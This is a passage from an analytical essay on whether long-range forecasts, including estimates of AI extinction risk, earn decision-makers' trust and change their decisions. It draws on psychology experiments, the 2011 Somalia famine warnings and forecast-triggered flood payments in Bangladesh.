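When the first questions close in 2030, the researchers can check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. If they do, that will show that the questions matter to the forecasters, but not that the events make extinction more likely. For other long-run outcomes, researchers can check such a link against past cases. Karger and colleagues mention economists who estimate a programme's long-run effects from early results known to correlate with later ones. A conditional tree for extinction can't be checked this way because there are no past extinctions to compare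 it with.

Forecasts can also fail a consistency test before anyone knows the outcome. If someone updates their probability p correctly, the sum of the squared changes in p should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty, p(1 − p). A forecaster who goes from 2% to 12% and back has a total squared movement of 0.02 but is no less uncertain than at the start. One such swing proves little, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is overreacting to news. Karger and colleagues propose watching for this excess volatility, an idea they take from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. But someone who ignores all news shows no excess volatility, so passing the test is not evidence of accuracy.

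### Accuracy multiplied by warning time

A shorter horizon makes a forecast more accurate but leaves less time to act. Karger and colleagues try to find the best compromise with a formula in which usefulness equals accuracy times rapidity of delivery. "Rapidity" here means warning time, so it increases with the horizon.

For a forecast t years ahead, they use

accuracy = (short-term accuracy) × d^√t

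rapidity = log √(1 + t) + 0.1.

The decay constant d is below 1, and accuracy falls faster when d is lower. They try 0.75 for ordinary forecasting and 0.9 for forecasting with reciprocal scoring, whose quick feedback they expect to keep people closer to the data. The table sets short-term accuracy at 1 and uses base-10 logarithms, which keep rapidity below 1 for the first 62 years.

| Years ahead | Rapidity | Accuracy, fast decay | Usefulness, fast decay | Accuracy, slow decay | Usefulness, slow decay |
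|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Usefulness peaks at about six years with fast decay. With slow decay, it peaks at about 25 years and stays nearly flat for decades. If rapidity stopped rising at 1, the usefulness of the tournament's forecasts for 2100, which were 78 years ahead, would be 0.08 with fast decay and 0.39 with slow decay.

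All these parameters are guesses, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is best used to identify what to measure. Nobody has measured d over 50 years, yet raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 makes a 50-year forecast almost four times as useful. Choosing 0.9 also means assuming that reciprocal scoring keeps long-run forecasts accurate, which researchers most need to test.

Because the formula leaves out the baseline, it can also lead a ministry to choose the wrong horizon. Suppose that extending a trend and forecasting are equally accurate over two years, both at 0.67, but that over 50 years the trend falls to 0.05 and forecasting only to 0.13. With fast decay, the formula gives the two-year forecast a higher usefulness than the 50-year one, 0.23 compared with 0.12. But a ministry that already has the trend line would gain only from the 50-year forecast. If the alternatives lose accuracy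 faster than forecasting does, forecasting could therefore satisfy the accuracy condition more easily at long horizons, even though every method is less accurate there.

### Whether short-run forecasts are enough

If accuracy falls quickly over longer horizons, decision-makers might manage without long-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues base this on an economic model by Millner and Heyen (2021), in which policymakers keep adjusting a policy as new information arrives. Under a wide range of simulated conditions, short-run forecasts could replace long-run ones with acceptable losses, as long as policymakers could still change course. Karger and colleagues conclude that human survival may be better seen as a series of five-to-ten-year challenges than as a single century-long one.

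This works for the health ministry if it can have a $3 billion vaccine ready within a year. Suppose that a dangerous strain circulates in one year out of 20, that a pandemic then has a 10% chance of starting the following year, and that there is otherwise no danger. The chance of a pandemic over a decade is about 5%. The ministry can wait to buy the vaccine until a strain appears and the chance rises to 10%, well above its 3% threshold, so a ten-year forecast would add nothing.

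If the vaccine takes three years to make, a one-year warning comes too late, however accurate it is. The ministry has to decide before any strain appears, using the long-run chance. How far ahead the ministry needs to forecast depends on how long its protection takes to prepare. Karger and colleagues write that a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous might reduce risk within months, while money for research on AI alignment or carbon capture would take longer to have an effect.

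Some choices also cannot be revised. A government that approves a dangerous technology may be unable to withdraw it once other countries have copied it, and nobody can correct a policy after extinction. Millner and Heyen's condition fails in such cases, which are common among the risks that worry people most.

Funders also have to divide this year's money between risks that may be decades away. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.01% by 2030 and 1% by 2100, so about 99% of the risk through 2100 comes after 2030. A funder who looked only at the 2030 figure might reasonably do nothing for now, if later forecasts would rise early enough to leave time to prepare. But we can't tell from a good record on two-year questions whether they would, because that is also a question about the long run.

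## What makes decision-makers trust a forecast

An official who receives a forecast for 2100 cannot wait to see whether it was right, so the forecaster has to earn trust in some other way. Most experiments on how people decide whom to trust use students and short tasks whose answers the experimenters know.

### Confident advisers

Psychologists have two theories about how an adviser's confidence affects trust. In the first, people use confidence as a shortcut and believe whoever sounds most certain. In the second, people check whether advisers' confidence matches their accuracy, and trust them less if they are confident and wrong.

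Experiments on how people judge eyewitnesses support the second theory. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues ran two experiments with college students. A mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether the witness's confidence had been justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

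Those participants learned about the mistakes without any effort. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. In their first study, 184 people, over 90% of them students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then named a ten-pound range with about 95% or about 30% confidence. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight each time. The table shows how credible they found each adviser on a five-point scale.

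| Adviser | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Sah and colleagues also measured how much weight people gave the advice, based on how far they moved from their first guess towards the adviser's. People gave accurate advisers an average weight of 84% and inaccurate ones 54%, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. So people relied heavily even on advisers they had seen make repeated mistakes.

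The second study had 377 participants, some of whom never learned the correct answers. They gave confident advisers' advice a weight of 93% and unconfident advisers' advice 60%, regardless of the advisers' accuracy. Other participants could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate their adviser was on the next photograph. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Participants who never did so gave confident advisers' advice a weight of 83% and unconfident advisers' advice 42%. Those who did so at least once weighted the two almost equally.

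Declining to pay may have been sensible, since the price of one ticket was half the most anyone could win on a photograph. But a ministry considering a forecast of a catastrophe is usually like the people who never saw the answers. If officials behave as the students did, they will give more weight to whichever forecaster sounds most certain.

Officials can still ask what evidence supports a forecast. In experiments reported in *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who turned out to be right. The paper describes a witness who confidently mistakes one identical twin for the other, and another who names the right person although camera footage shows that the witness could not have seen the face. The results are encouraging for forecasts about distant events,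 because forecasters can show their evidence long before anyone knows the outcome.

People may read too much into an outcome once it is known. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had participants judge how well informed others were by comparing their reports with what happened. The judges overreacted to whether a report proved accurate. Suppose the health ministry thinks that its own 2% and the forecasting team's 5% are equally likely to be the right chance of a pandemic within a decade. After a decade without one, it should still give the team's figure a 49% chance of being right. Even a pandemic should raise that chance only from 50% to 71%.

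### Errors and false alarms

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested whether stating a probability preserves trust when weather forecasts miss. They had 304 students play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, the students could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth its cost when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. Students who managed their budgets well earned cash.

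Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else, and a second also got a computer's advice on whether to salt. A third also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a fourth saw that chance as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". For half of the nights, the forecast errors were twice as large. The table shows how much worse people's choices were than the best possible ones, in expected dollars per night, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a five-point scale. It covers the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts and whose data the researchers kept.

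| Forecast | Loss with small errors | Loss with large errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Students who saw probabilities made better choices and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a temperature. Larger forecast errors added about $260 a night to the losses of students who saw probabilities, compared with about $380 for the others.

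However, students who began with the less accurate forecasts did not benefit significantly from seeing probabilities. Even after the forecasts improved, these students made worse choices than those who had seen the more accurate ones first.

Showing people probabilities may not prompt them to act against unlikely disasters. When salting was worth its cost, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. The students who saw a percentage still did better overall, because they wasted less salt and took their risks mostly on nights when freezing was less likely. But they tended not to act when the chance looked small, as a ministry with a 3% threshold would have to do.

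The wording of a probability also matters. Raftery describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning of winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they knew the chance that the wind would be above 20 knots, and far more when they knew the chance that it would be below 20 knots, although either figure implies the other.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a later experiment that varied how often the computer advised 354 participants to salt before a night that stayed above freezing. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice. The researchers called the effect moderate and believed this was the first controlled evidence of it in weather decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The Society for Risk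 Analysis's announcement, published under the same title by PR Newswire (2015), reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

Outside the laboratory, some studies of tornado warnings have found that people who experienced more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but other studies of tornadoes and hurricanes have found no clear effect. Residents of the American town of Carnation said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that repeated false alarms had taught them to wait when the evacuation siren sounded. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody else came.

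Officials may react the same way. Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's account of a 2014 snowstorm in Atlanta. City officials had received clear, timely warnings, but they had also experienced false alarms and kept schools and government offices open. About a million drivers then tried to leave at once on icy roads, causing an 18-hour traffic jam. It is hard to know from a single case whether the false alarms caused the decision.

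False alarms are unavoidable when the threshold for acting is low. If a ministry buys a stockpile whenever a calibrated forecaster gives a pandemic a 5% chance, no pandemic will follow 19 times out of 20. Officials who count each false alarm as a mistake will lose trust in the forecaster, even though the forecasts were calibrated. Giving officials the 5% figure makes this misunderstanding less likely than issuing a warning without it, because a decade without a pandemic doesn't contradict a 5% forecast.

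### Models that people ignore

People sometimes refuse to use a statistical model that is more accurate than they are, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. But people may also ignore a model because they think too highly of their own judgement.

In three experiments by Sieck and Arkes, people used five pieces of information to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the answer given by an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely did, and they were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation. They stayed overconfident even when they were told the right answers or given ordinary feedback on their calibration. In the third experiment, a stronger form of calibration feedback made people less overconfident and more willing to use the equation, and their judgements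 improved.

This suggests that a ministry may trust an outside forecast more after testing its own staff. It could test them on ordinary questions whose answers will soon be known.

The road-salting experiment shows how much people can lose by ignoring a good model. The computer's advice was based on the true chance of freezing and the 17% threshold, so anyone who followed it every night would have made the best choices. Students who received the advice still lost an average of $127 a night with the more accurate forecasts, and they trusted those forecasts hardly more than students without advice did. They knew that the computer took account of the forecast, its uncertainty and the costs of salting or not salting, but nobody had explained the 17% threshold.

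### What users and officials ask for

People who use forecasts at work often say they want an explanation along with the number. The National Research Council reports that American power companies are generally comfortable with probabilities but want to know the reasons behind a seasonal forecast. Company officials complained that forecasters did not say how accurate their winter forecasts were, and that it was hard to reach an expert who could say how far to trust a particular forecast. Clients of a large private weather company wanted the worst case, the forecaster's best guess and how confident the forecaster was in it. They often asked what the forecaster would do in their place, and checked several sources to see how uncertain a forecast was.

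Most of the US National Weather Service customers in one survey wanted to know how uncertain forecasts were but were much less interested in probabilities. Such answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour. In two studies by Sah and colleagues, how credible people said an adviser was correlated only weakly to moderately with how far they followed the advice (0.20 and 0.44).

Users also have reason to ask what a forecaster gains from being believed. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Raftery suggests that officials may prefer a single number to a range or a probability because they can more easily blame the forecaster if a single number proves wrong.

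Studies of officials are scarce, and none of the experiments described above tested them. *Understanding the use of forecast uncertainty information in decision making* (2009) had a broader sample than most, about 1,500 respondents to a nationwide survey, but the questions were about imaginary floods and frosts. Much of what the National Research Council reports about emergency managers and transport agencies comes from presentations to its committee, which usefully describe these groups' problems but do not measure trust.

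Raftery gives a rare example of politicians adopting a probabilistic forecast. The International Whaling Commission, made up mostly of politicians and senior civil servants from about 40 countries, had to decide how many bowhead whales Inuit communities could hunt. The hunt had to stay below the number that could be killed without shrinking the population, but nobody knew that number exactly. Until 1991, scientists ran a population model with high, low and central assumptions and used the results as a rough range. The commission's scientific committee then rejected this method because nobody could say how probable the range was.

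Raftery and colleagues calculated a full probability distribution for the limit, and the committee recommended its 5th percentile, which the true limit had a 95% chance of exceeding. The commission accepted this figure and set a quota slightly below it. It used the approach for the next ten years, while the whale population grew and the hunt continued.

The commissioners mostly paid attention to that one number and ignored the rest of the distribution. They had to agree only that a 5% risk of shrinking the population was acceptable, not on how many whales a community's traditions were worth. Raftery helped to develop the method, so this is not an independent account, and nobody compared what the commission did with what it would have done without the method. Still, the case shows that politicians can accept a forecast from scientists they rely on when it is given as one cautious figure they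 can use directly.

In *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock*, Ruhl (2022) writes that policymakers struggle to make sense of forecasting platforms that give them only probabilities. Cosmic Bazaar is a British government platform on which civil servants forecast world events. Ruhl, who works for a charity that funds forecasting research, credits it with making senior policymakers pay more attention to a growing terrorist threat in Mozambique.

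Officials can interpret even a clear number very differently. As head of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%. That would be five times the threshold for acting in the ministry's pandemic decision.

### When trust is deserved

Trust in a forecast is useful only if the forecast deserves it. Suppose the health ministry's own epidemiologists put the chance of a pandemic within a decade at 10%, so the ministry plans to buy the $3 billion stockpile. A forecasting team then puts the chance at 1%. The table shows the expected results, compared with what would have happened if the team had said nothing.

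| Forecast of 1% | Ministry trusts it and cancels | Ministry ignores it and buys |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (the right figure is 1%) | $2 billion better off | no change |
| Inaccurate (the right figure is 10%) | $7 billion worse off | no change |

Cancelling saves $3 billion, but it exposes the country to expected harm of $1 billion if the forecast is accurate and $10 billion if it is inaccurate. Trusting an inaccurate forecast therefore leads to an expected net loss of $7 billion, while ignoring an accurate one forgoes an expected net gain of only $2 billion. The ministry should cancel only if it is more than 78% sure that the team is right and its own epidemiologists are wrong.

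Acting on an alarming forecast takes less trust. If the ministry's own figure is 2% and the team says 5%, buying the stockpile gains $2 billion if the team is right and loses $1 billion if the ministry is. The ministry should then buy if it is more than one-third sure of the team's figure, because ignoring a good forecast would lose twice as much as trusting a bad one. The trust a forecaster has to earn therefore depends on what the ministry would do without the forecast and how bad each mistake would be.

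Bad forecasts have also hurt businesses. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google data scientist's claim that flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of Target Canada, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores. One of the 21 experts interviewed for the paper had seen forecasters become so fascinated by producing forecasts that they gave little thought to how people would use them.

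Some ways of winning trust work equally well for good and bad forecasts. Confidence is the clearest example, because people who never learn the outcomes trust confident advisers more, whether or not the advice is accurate. Stated probabilities may be another, but the road-salting experiment used only reliable ones, so it could not show whether students would also have trusted unreliable ones.

Trying to protect trust can also make forecasts worse. Some weather agencies recommend keeping successive forecasts for the same day consistent. But forecasts usually become more accurate as the day approaches, so a forecaster who avoids changing them may be withholding better information. Forecasters can earn trust more safely by publishing evidence that others can check, such as their past scores and the reasons for a forecast.

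### Whether a guess can justify a policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability has to be able to explain it to the people its policy burdens, and only the forecaster can provide that explanation. They accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find such forecasts helpful.

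Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. They think no past event is similar enough to extinction through AI. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, for example, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

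The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

The remaining basis for trust is the forecaster's judgement. A good track record could justify relying on it without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They also argue that we cannot use scores to identify forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two people forecasting events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always states the true chance, and the other does the same except when it is below 1%,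 when they say 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first would get the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are enormous because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in a hundred. If every question were instead about a one-in-a-million event, the expected odds against someone who always said 1% would reach 20 to 1 after about 300 independent questions. So a test like this could in principle detect exaggeration. But the result would matter for AI only if skill on those questions carried over to forecasting extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection to track records still applies.

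Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates of existential risk from AI are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They give less attention to reasons the estimates might be too low. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and that high estimates are being used to justify such restrictions.

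They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. They support forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects, and do not ask anyone to stop publishing estimates of extinction risk.

The main reply to governments that refuse to use a number is that their decisions still imply one. Suppose a restriction would cost $500 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above 5%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.1% and experts put it at 12%, so the restriction would be worth its cost by the experts' estimate but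 not by the superforecasters'. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below 5%, as the superforecasters estimated.

A reader of the essay argued that if the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

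This reply is convincing about costs and benefits, but it does not fully answer the argument about legitimacy. A court can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty because the prosecution has not met the standard of proof. Similarly, a government could refuse to restrict AI without believing that the risk is below 5%. It would then have to defend that standard to the people a catastrophe would harm, who have not agreed to bear the risk either.

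The argument also applies less strongly to lower-stakes policies, for which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say forecasts need less justification. Buying a vaccine stockpile costs taxpayers money but does not forbid anything, so a ministry might reasonably buy one based on a forecast that it would not accept as grounds for a ban.

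## From a trusted forecast to a changed decision

To change a decision, a trusted forecast must answer a question on which the decision depends, arrive in time, cross the decision-maker's threshold for acting, and reach someone with the power and money to act. A ministry that fully believes the forecasters' 5% may still not buy the stockpile. The forecast might cover every kind of pandemic, while the vaccine works only against influenza. It might arrive after the budget closes, or the finance ministry might have to approve the purchase and never see the figure.

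### The Somalia famine warnings

In July 2011 the United Nations declared a famine in southern Somalia. According to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017), the famine of 2010 to 2012 probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five.

In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government's aid agency funded at the time, forecast poor rains and said they might undo recent gains in food security, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) says that warnings continued throughout the 11 months before famine was declared, including one in March 2011 that specifically warned of famine. It describes the warnings as notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality, though this is the network's judgement of its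 own work.

Donors had to decide whether to pay for a large relief effort before they knew that the rains had failed, and the warnings gave them only part of the information they needed. FEWS NET wrote in March that a poor season "could result in a major crisis" and that the areas at risk needed close monitoring, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why doesn't predicting African famines prevent them?* This gave donors a reason to keep watching, but no estimate of how likely the crisis was or how many lives early aid would save. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists the lack of definite statements about future deaths and donors' difficulty with probabilities among the reasons they failed to act. Ruhl describes a similar mismatch in geopolitical forecasting, where forecasters do best on narrow, short-term questions with clear answers, while policymakers mostly care about broad,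 long-term ones.

The warnings arrived in time, but donors waited for a famine declaration, which could come only after many people had died. ENN reports that relief did not expand until the declaration. An area meets the standard for famine when more than 30% of people are acutely malnourished, more than 20% of households face extreme food shortages, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a region of a million people, more than 200 people must be dying each day before anyone can declare a famine.

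Funding for Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia rose after the first warnings and a UN appeal in November 2010, according to ENN, but it became large only after heavy media coverage in June and July 2011. In effect, donors used a much higher threshold for acting than the one that would have saved the most lives.

An official who trusts a forecast can still have good personal reasons not to act on it. Suppose early aid would cost $100 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if a famine was coming, but do no good otherwise. The agency's threshold is 10%, so an official who believes a 30% forecast should recommend the aid. But suppose the blame for wasting $100 million would hurt the official's career four-fifths as much as the blame for failing to prevent a famine. The official's own threshold is then 4/(4 + 5), or 44%, so the official does not recommend the aid, and trusting the 30% forecast more would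 not change that. FEWS NET concluded that without incentives for early action, preventable food emergencies would probably continue however good the warnings were.

Forecasters may face the same incentives. Research by Simon Mason, reported in Third World Resurgence, found that both forecasters and users fear being proved wrong, and that forecasters were reluctant to issue strong warnings even when their models showed a high chance of extreme conditions. His review did not include FEWS NET's forecasts for the Horn of Africa.

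The warnings also reached people who could do little about them. The president of Puntland, an autonomous region in northern Somalia, announced a drought emergency in November 2010 and asked for international help. He already believed the danger was real, but he depended on foreign donors to pay for a response. The donors had the money, but the conflict in Somalia made giving it politically complicated.

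In Somalia, accurate and timely warnings failed to produce an adequate response. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* describes delay as a defining characteristic of food emergencies in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel over three decades, so Somalia was not an isolated case. But a list of famines leaves out the warnings that no famine followed, so we cannot tell from it how often donors would have wasted money by acting on every warning.

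### Releasing money automatically

Humanitarian agencies usually ask for money after a disaster has begun. Lydia Poole, of the Centre for Disaster Protection, writes that this makes help slow, often inadequate and open to political influence. In forecast-based funding, also called anticipatory action, agencies agree before a disaster on a forecast that will trigger payment, a plan for what to do, and a source of money. When a forecast meets the trigger, the money is released without a new appeal.

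The UN designed pilot schemes of this kind for Somalia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Malawi. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* traces them to a 2018 change of strategy by the UN's emergency relief coordinator, Mark Lowcock.

The Bangladesh scheme covered floods on the Jamuna River and had two triggers. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the triggers worked in July 2020.

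- The "readiness" trigger required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed a level it reaches about once in five years. This happened on 4 July. The World Food Programme then began telephoning households to check their details.
- The "activation" trigger required the river to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, with a five-day forecast. This happened on 11 July and committed the agency to paying.

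The design follows the logic of the cost-loss model. Telephone calls are cheap, so an uncertain forecast is enough to justify them. Payments cost much more, so they require a later and more reliable forecast.

The agency sent money to the mobile accounts of 23,434 poor households, more than half of them on 14 July. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53, according to Anticipation Hub), enough to buy about two weeks' food. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the household's area. Similar aid for a severe flood in 2019 arrived 100 days after the peak.

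### What the Bangladesh payments achieved

Pople and colleagues could not assign the payments at random during an emergency, so their comparison group was households that missed out because of account problems. To save time, the agency paid through only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile money companies. Households on the same lists got nothing if their accounts with that company were missing, blocked or inactive. Interviewers telephoned 6,803 households due to receive money and 2,235 comparison households 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. The last row of the table comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood.

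| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | +4 percentage points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| Number of preparations for the flood, from 0 to 6 | 0.96 | +0.09 |
| Household moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 percentage points |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 percentage points |

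The households that received money also lost fewer animals, but they did not borrow significantly less or on better terms. Adults' diets were not clearly better at three months but were at five. By five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

The two groups lived in the same villages and were similar in most ways the researchers could check, but the people who received money were slightly better educated. The groups may also have differed in income or skills, which nobody had measured beforehand. The figure for going without food depends on people's memories of a flood five months earlier. Pople and colleagues had support from the UN humanitarian office whose pilot they were evaluating, but they registered their main measures in advance and reported results that did not favour the scheme.

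The study compares households that got money with households that did not, so it cannot show whether early money is better than the same amount later. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of timing in a randomised trial of 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Every household in the main comparison received a flood warning and the same payment as others in its country, but some villages got the money within days of the flood's peak and others a month or more later.

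Before the second group was paid, households in the first group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and 6.8% lower on a measure of difficulty getting food. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Once both groups had been paid, they did not differ significantly. Early payment therefore gave people several better weeks without leaving them worse off later. Some of the researchers work for the World Food Programme, which runs the scheme.

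In Nepal, the first payments went out two days after the flood peaked. The forecast helped by speeding up the payments, although they came too late for families to use the money to prepare.

Anticipation Hub describes a less favourable evaluation from Bangladesh, which compared people who received cash before a flood with people who got only regular relief. Cash recipients did not borrow less and were more likely to be unable to work for an extended period afterwards. One suggested explanation is that the payment was too small.

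None of these studies measured the cost of false alarms. Pople and colleagues studied a single flood that the forecasters got right, and Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so paying the wrong people could not have worsened the results of either study. Pople and colleagues argue that errors matter less here because poor households benefit from money even without a flood.

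A forecast can be less accurate and still justify paying early when money paid on a false alarm does some good. Suppose each dollar does $1.50 of good if it arrives before a flood and $1.20 if it arrives afterwards. An agency that waits can count on the $1.20, because if no flood comes it can save the money for the next one. If a dollar paid on a false alarm still does $0.90 of good, paying early is better whenever the forecast has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a dollar paid on a false alarm does no good, that chance must be above 80%.

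### Trusting the rule

The agencies had already decided whether to believe the forecast when they agreed on the triggers, with no flood approaching and time to study the river's past behaviour. Nobody at the World Food Programme had to make that decision on 11 July 2020, and an official who feared blame for a false alarm could point to a rule everyone had accepted.

Under this arrangement, the funders have to trust the forecasting method, but not each forecast when it arrives. They must trust the method enough to put money behind it, and keep trusting it after false alarms, or they will cancel the scheme. The families did not need to trust the forecast either, because they could spend the money whatever they thought. The payment may itself have warned some of them, since only 60% of comparison households said they had received a warning.

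A ministry could use the same method for its pandemic stockpile. It could agree with the finance ministry now that it will buy the vaccine if a chosen panel's median forecast rises above 3%. This would remove the delay and some of the fear of blame.

A pandemic trigger would be harder to test than a flood trigger. A flood that comes once in five years should appear about six times in 30 years of records, so agencies can check roughly how a trigger would have performed. The ministry has only one comparable pandemic in 500 years. An automatic rule will also act on a forecast even if it is bad. And while vaccine manufacturers could not change the level of a river, they would have a reason to influence a panel whose median forecast could release $3 billion.

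### The dispute over forecasting's results

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold argued that funders in the effective altruism movement should stop paying for forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it without producing demonstrably better decisions. The critic contrasted this with charities that can point to about 200,000 lives saved from malaria or hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages.

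The critic had also made a five-figure sum on real-money prediction markets, and noted that someone with such a record would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. That makes the argument more credible than the same one from a rival for the grants. But the critic named recipients and rough amounts without showing how they added up to $100 million, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants accounts for less than half of that total. The critic's main evidence was the absence of public success stories.

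The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the evidence is confidential. According to the reply, the institute has informed AI companies' policies on increasingly capable models and advised senior American national security officials, but it can share the details only with its funders. The chief executive acknowledged having a job that depends on those funders, and also conceded having hoped that forecasting would be far more influential than it has been.

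The reply did give one example that outsiders can partly check. Coefficient Giving launched a grant programme for better tests of AI systems, and its public announcement cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years, but thought this progress would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. The funder told the institute that these views had played a part in the programme.

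Forecasts seem to have influenced this decision even though they were not very accurate. The tournament's forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several of the tests. But faster progress made new tests more urgent, so correcting the mistake would only have strengthened the case for the grants. Coefficient Giving also commissions research from the institute, so it is a friendlier audience than most governments. Nobody has shown that it would not have launched the programme without the forecasts, or that the new tests led to better decisions.

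Other participants in the debate pointed out that forecasts can influence decisions without improving them. One thought that advice based on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made AI companies' policies worse. Another objected that defenders of forecasting assume its influence is good. The chief executive answered that forecasting should be compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but it lowers the standard for all of them and doesn't show that forecasting meets it.

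One decision as good as buying the stockpile, with an expected gain of $2 billion, would repay $100 million 20 times over, so defenders can accept that most forecasts change no decisions. The critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a large benefit, because people are bad at estimating small chances. A researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies suggested pooling the confidential cases and estimating their value. The researcher knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

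### Accurate forecasts that organisations ignored

The founder of two companies that have provided forecasting platforms since 2006 agreed with the critic that few decisions had changed, but blamed the organisations. The companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks. The founder said clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, but never because the forecasts were inaccurate.

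In the founder's account, managers ignored very accurate forecasts about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake, giving up authority or losing some control over a decision. If this is right, neither greater accuracy nor more trust in the usual sense would have helped these organisations, since a manager may believe that a project will be late and still not want that on record.

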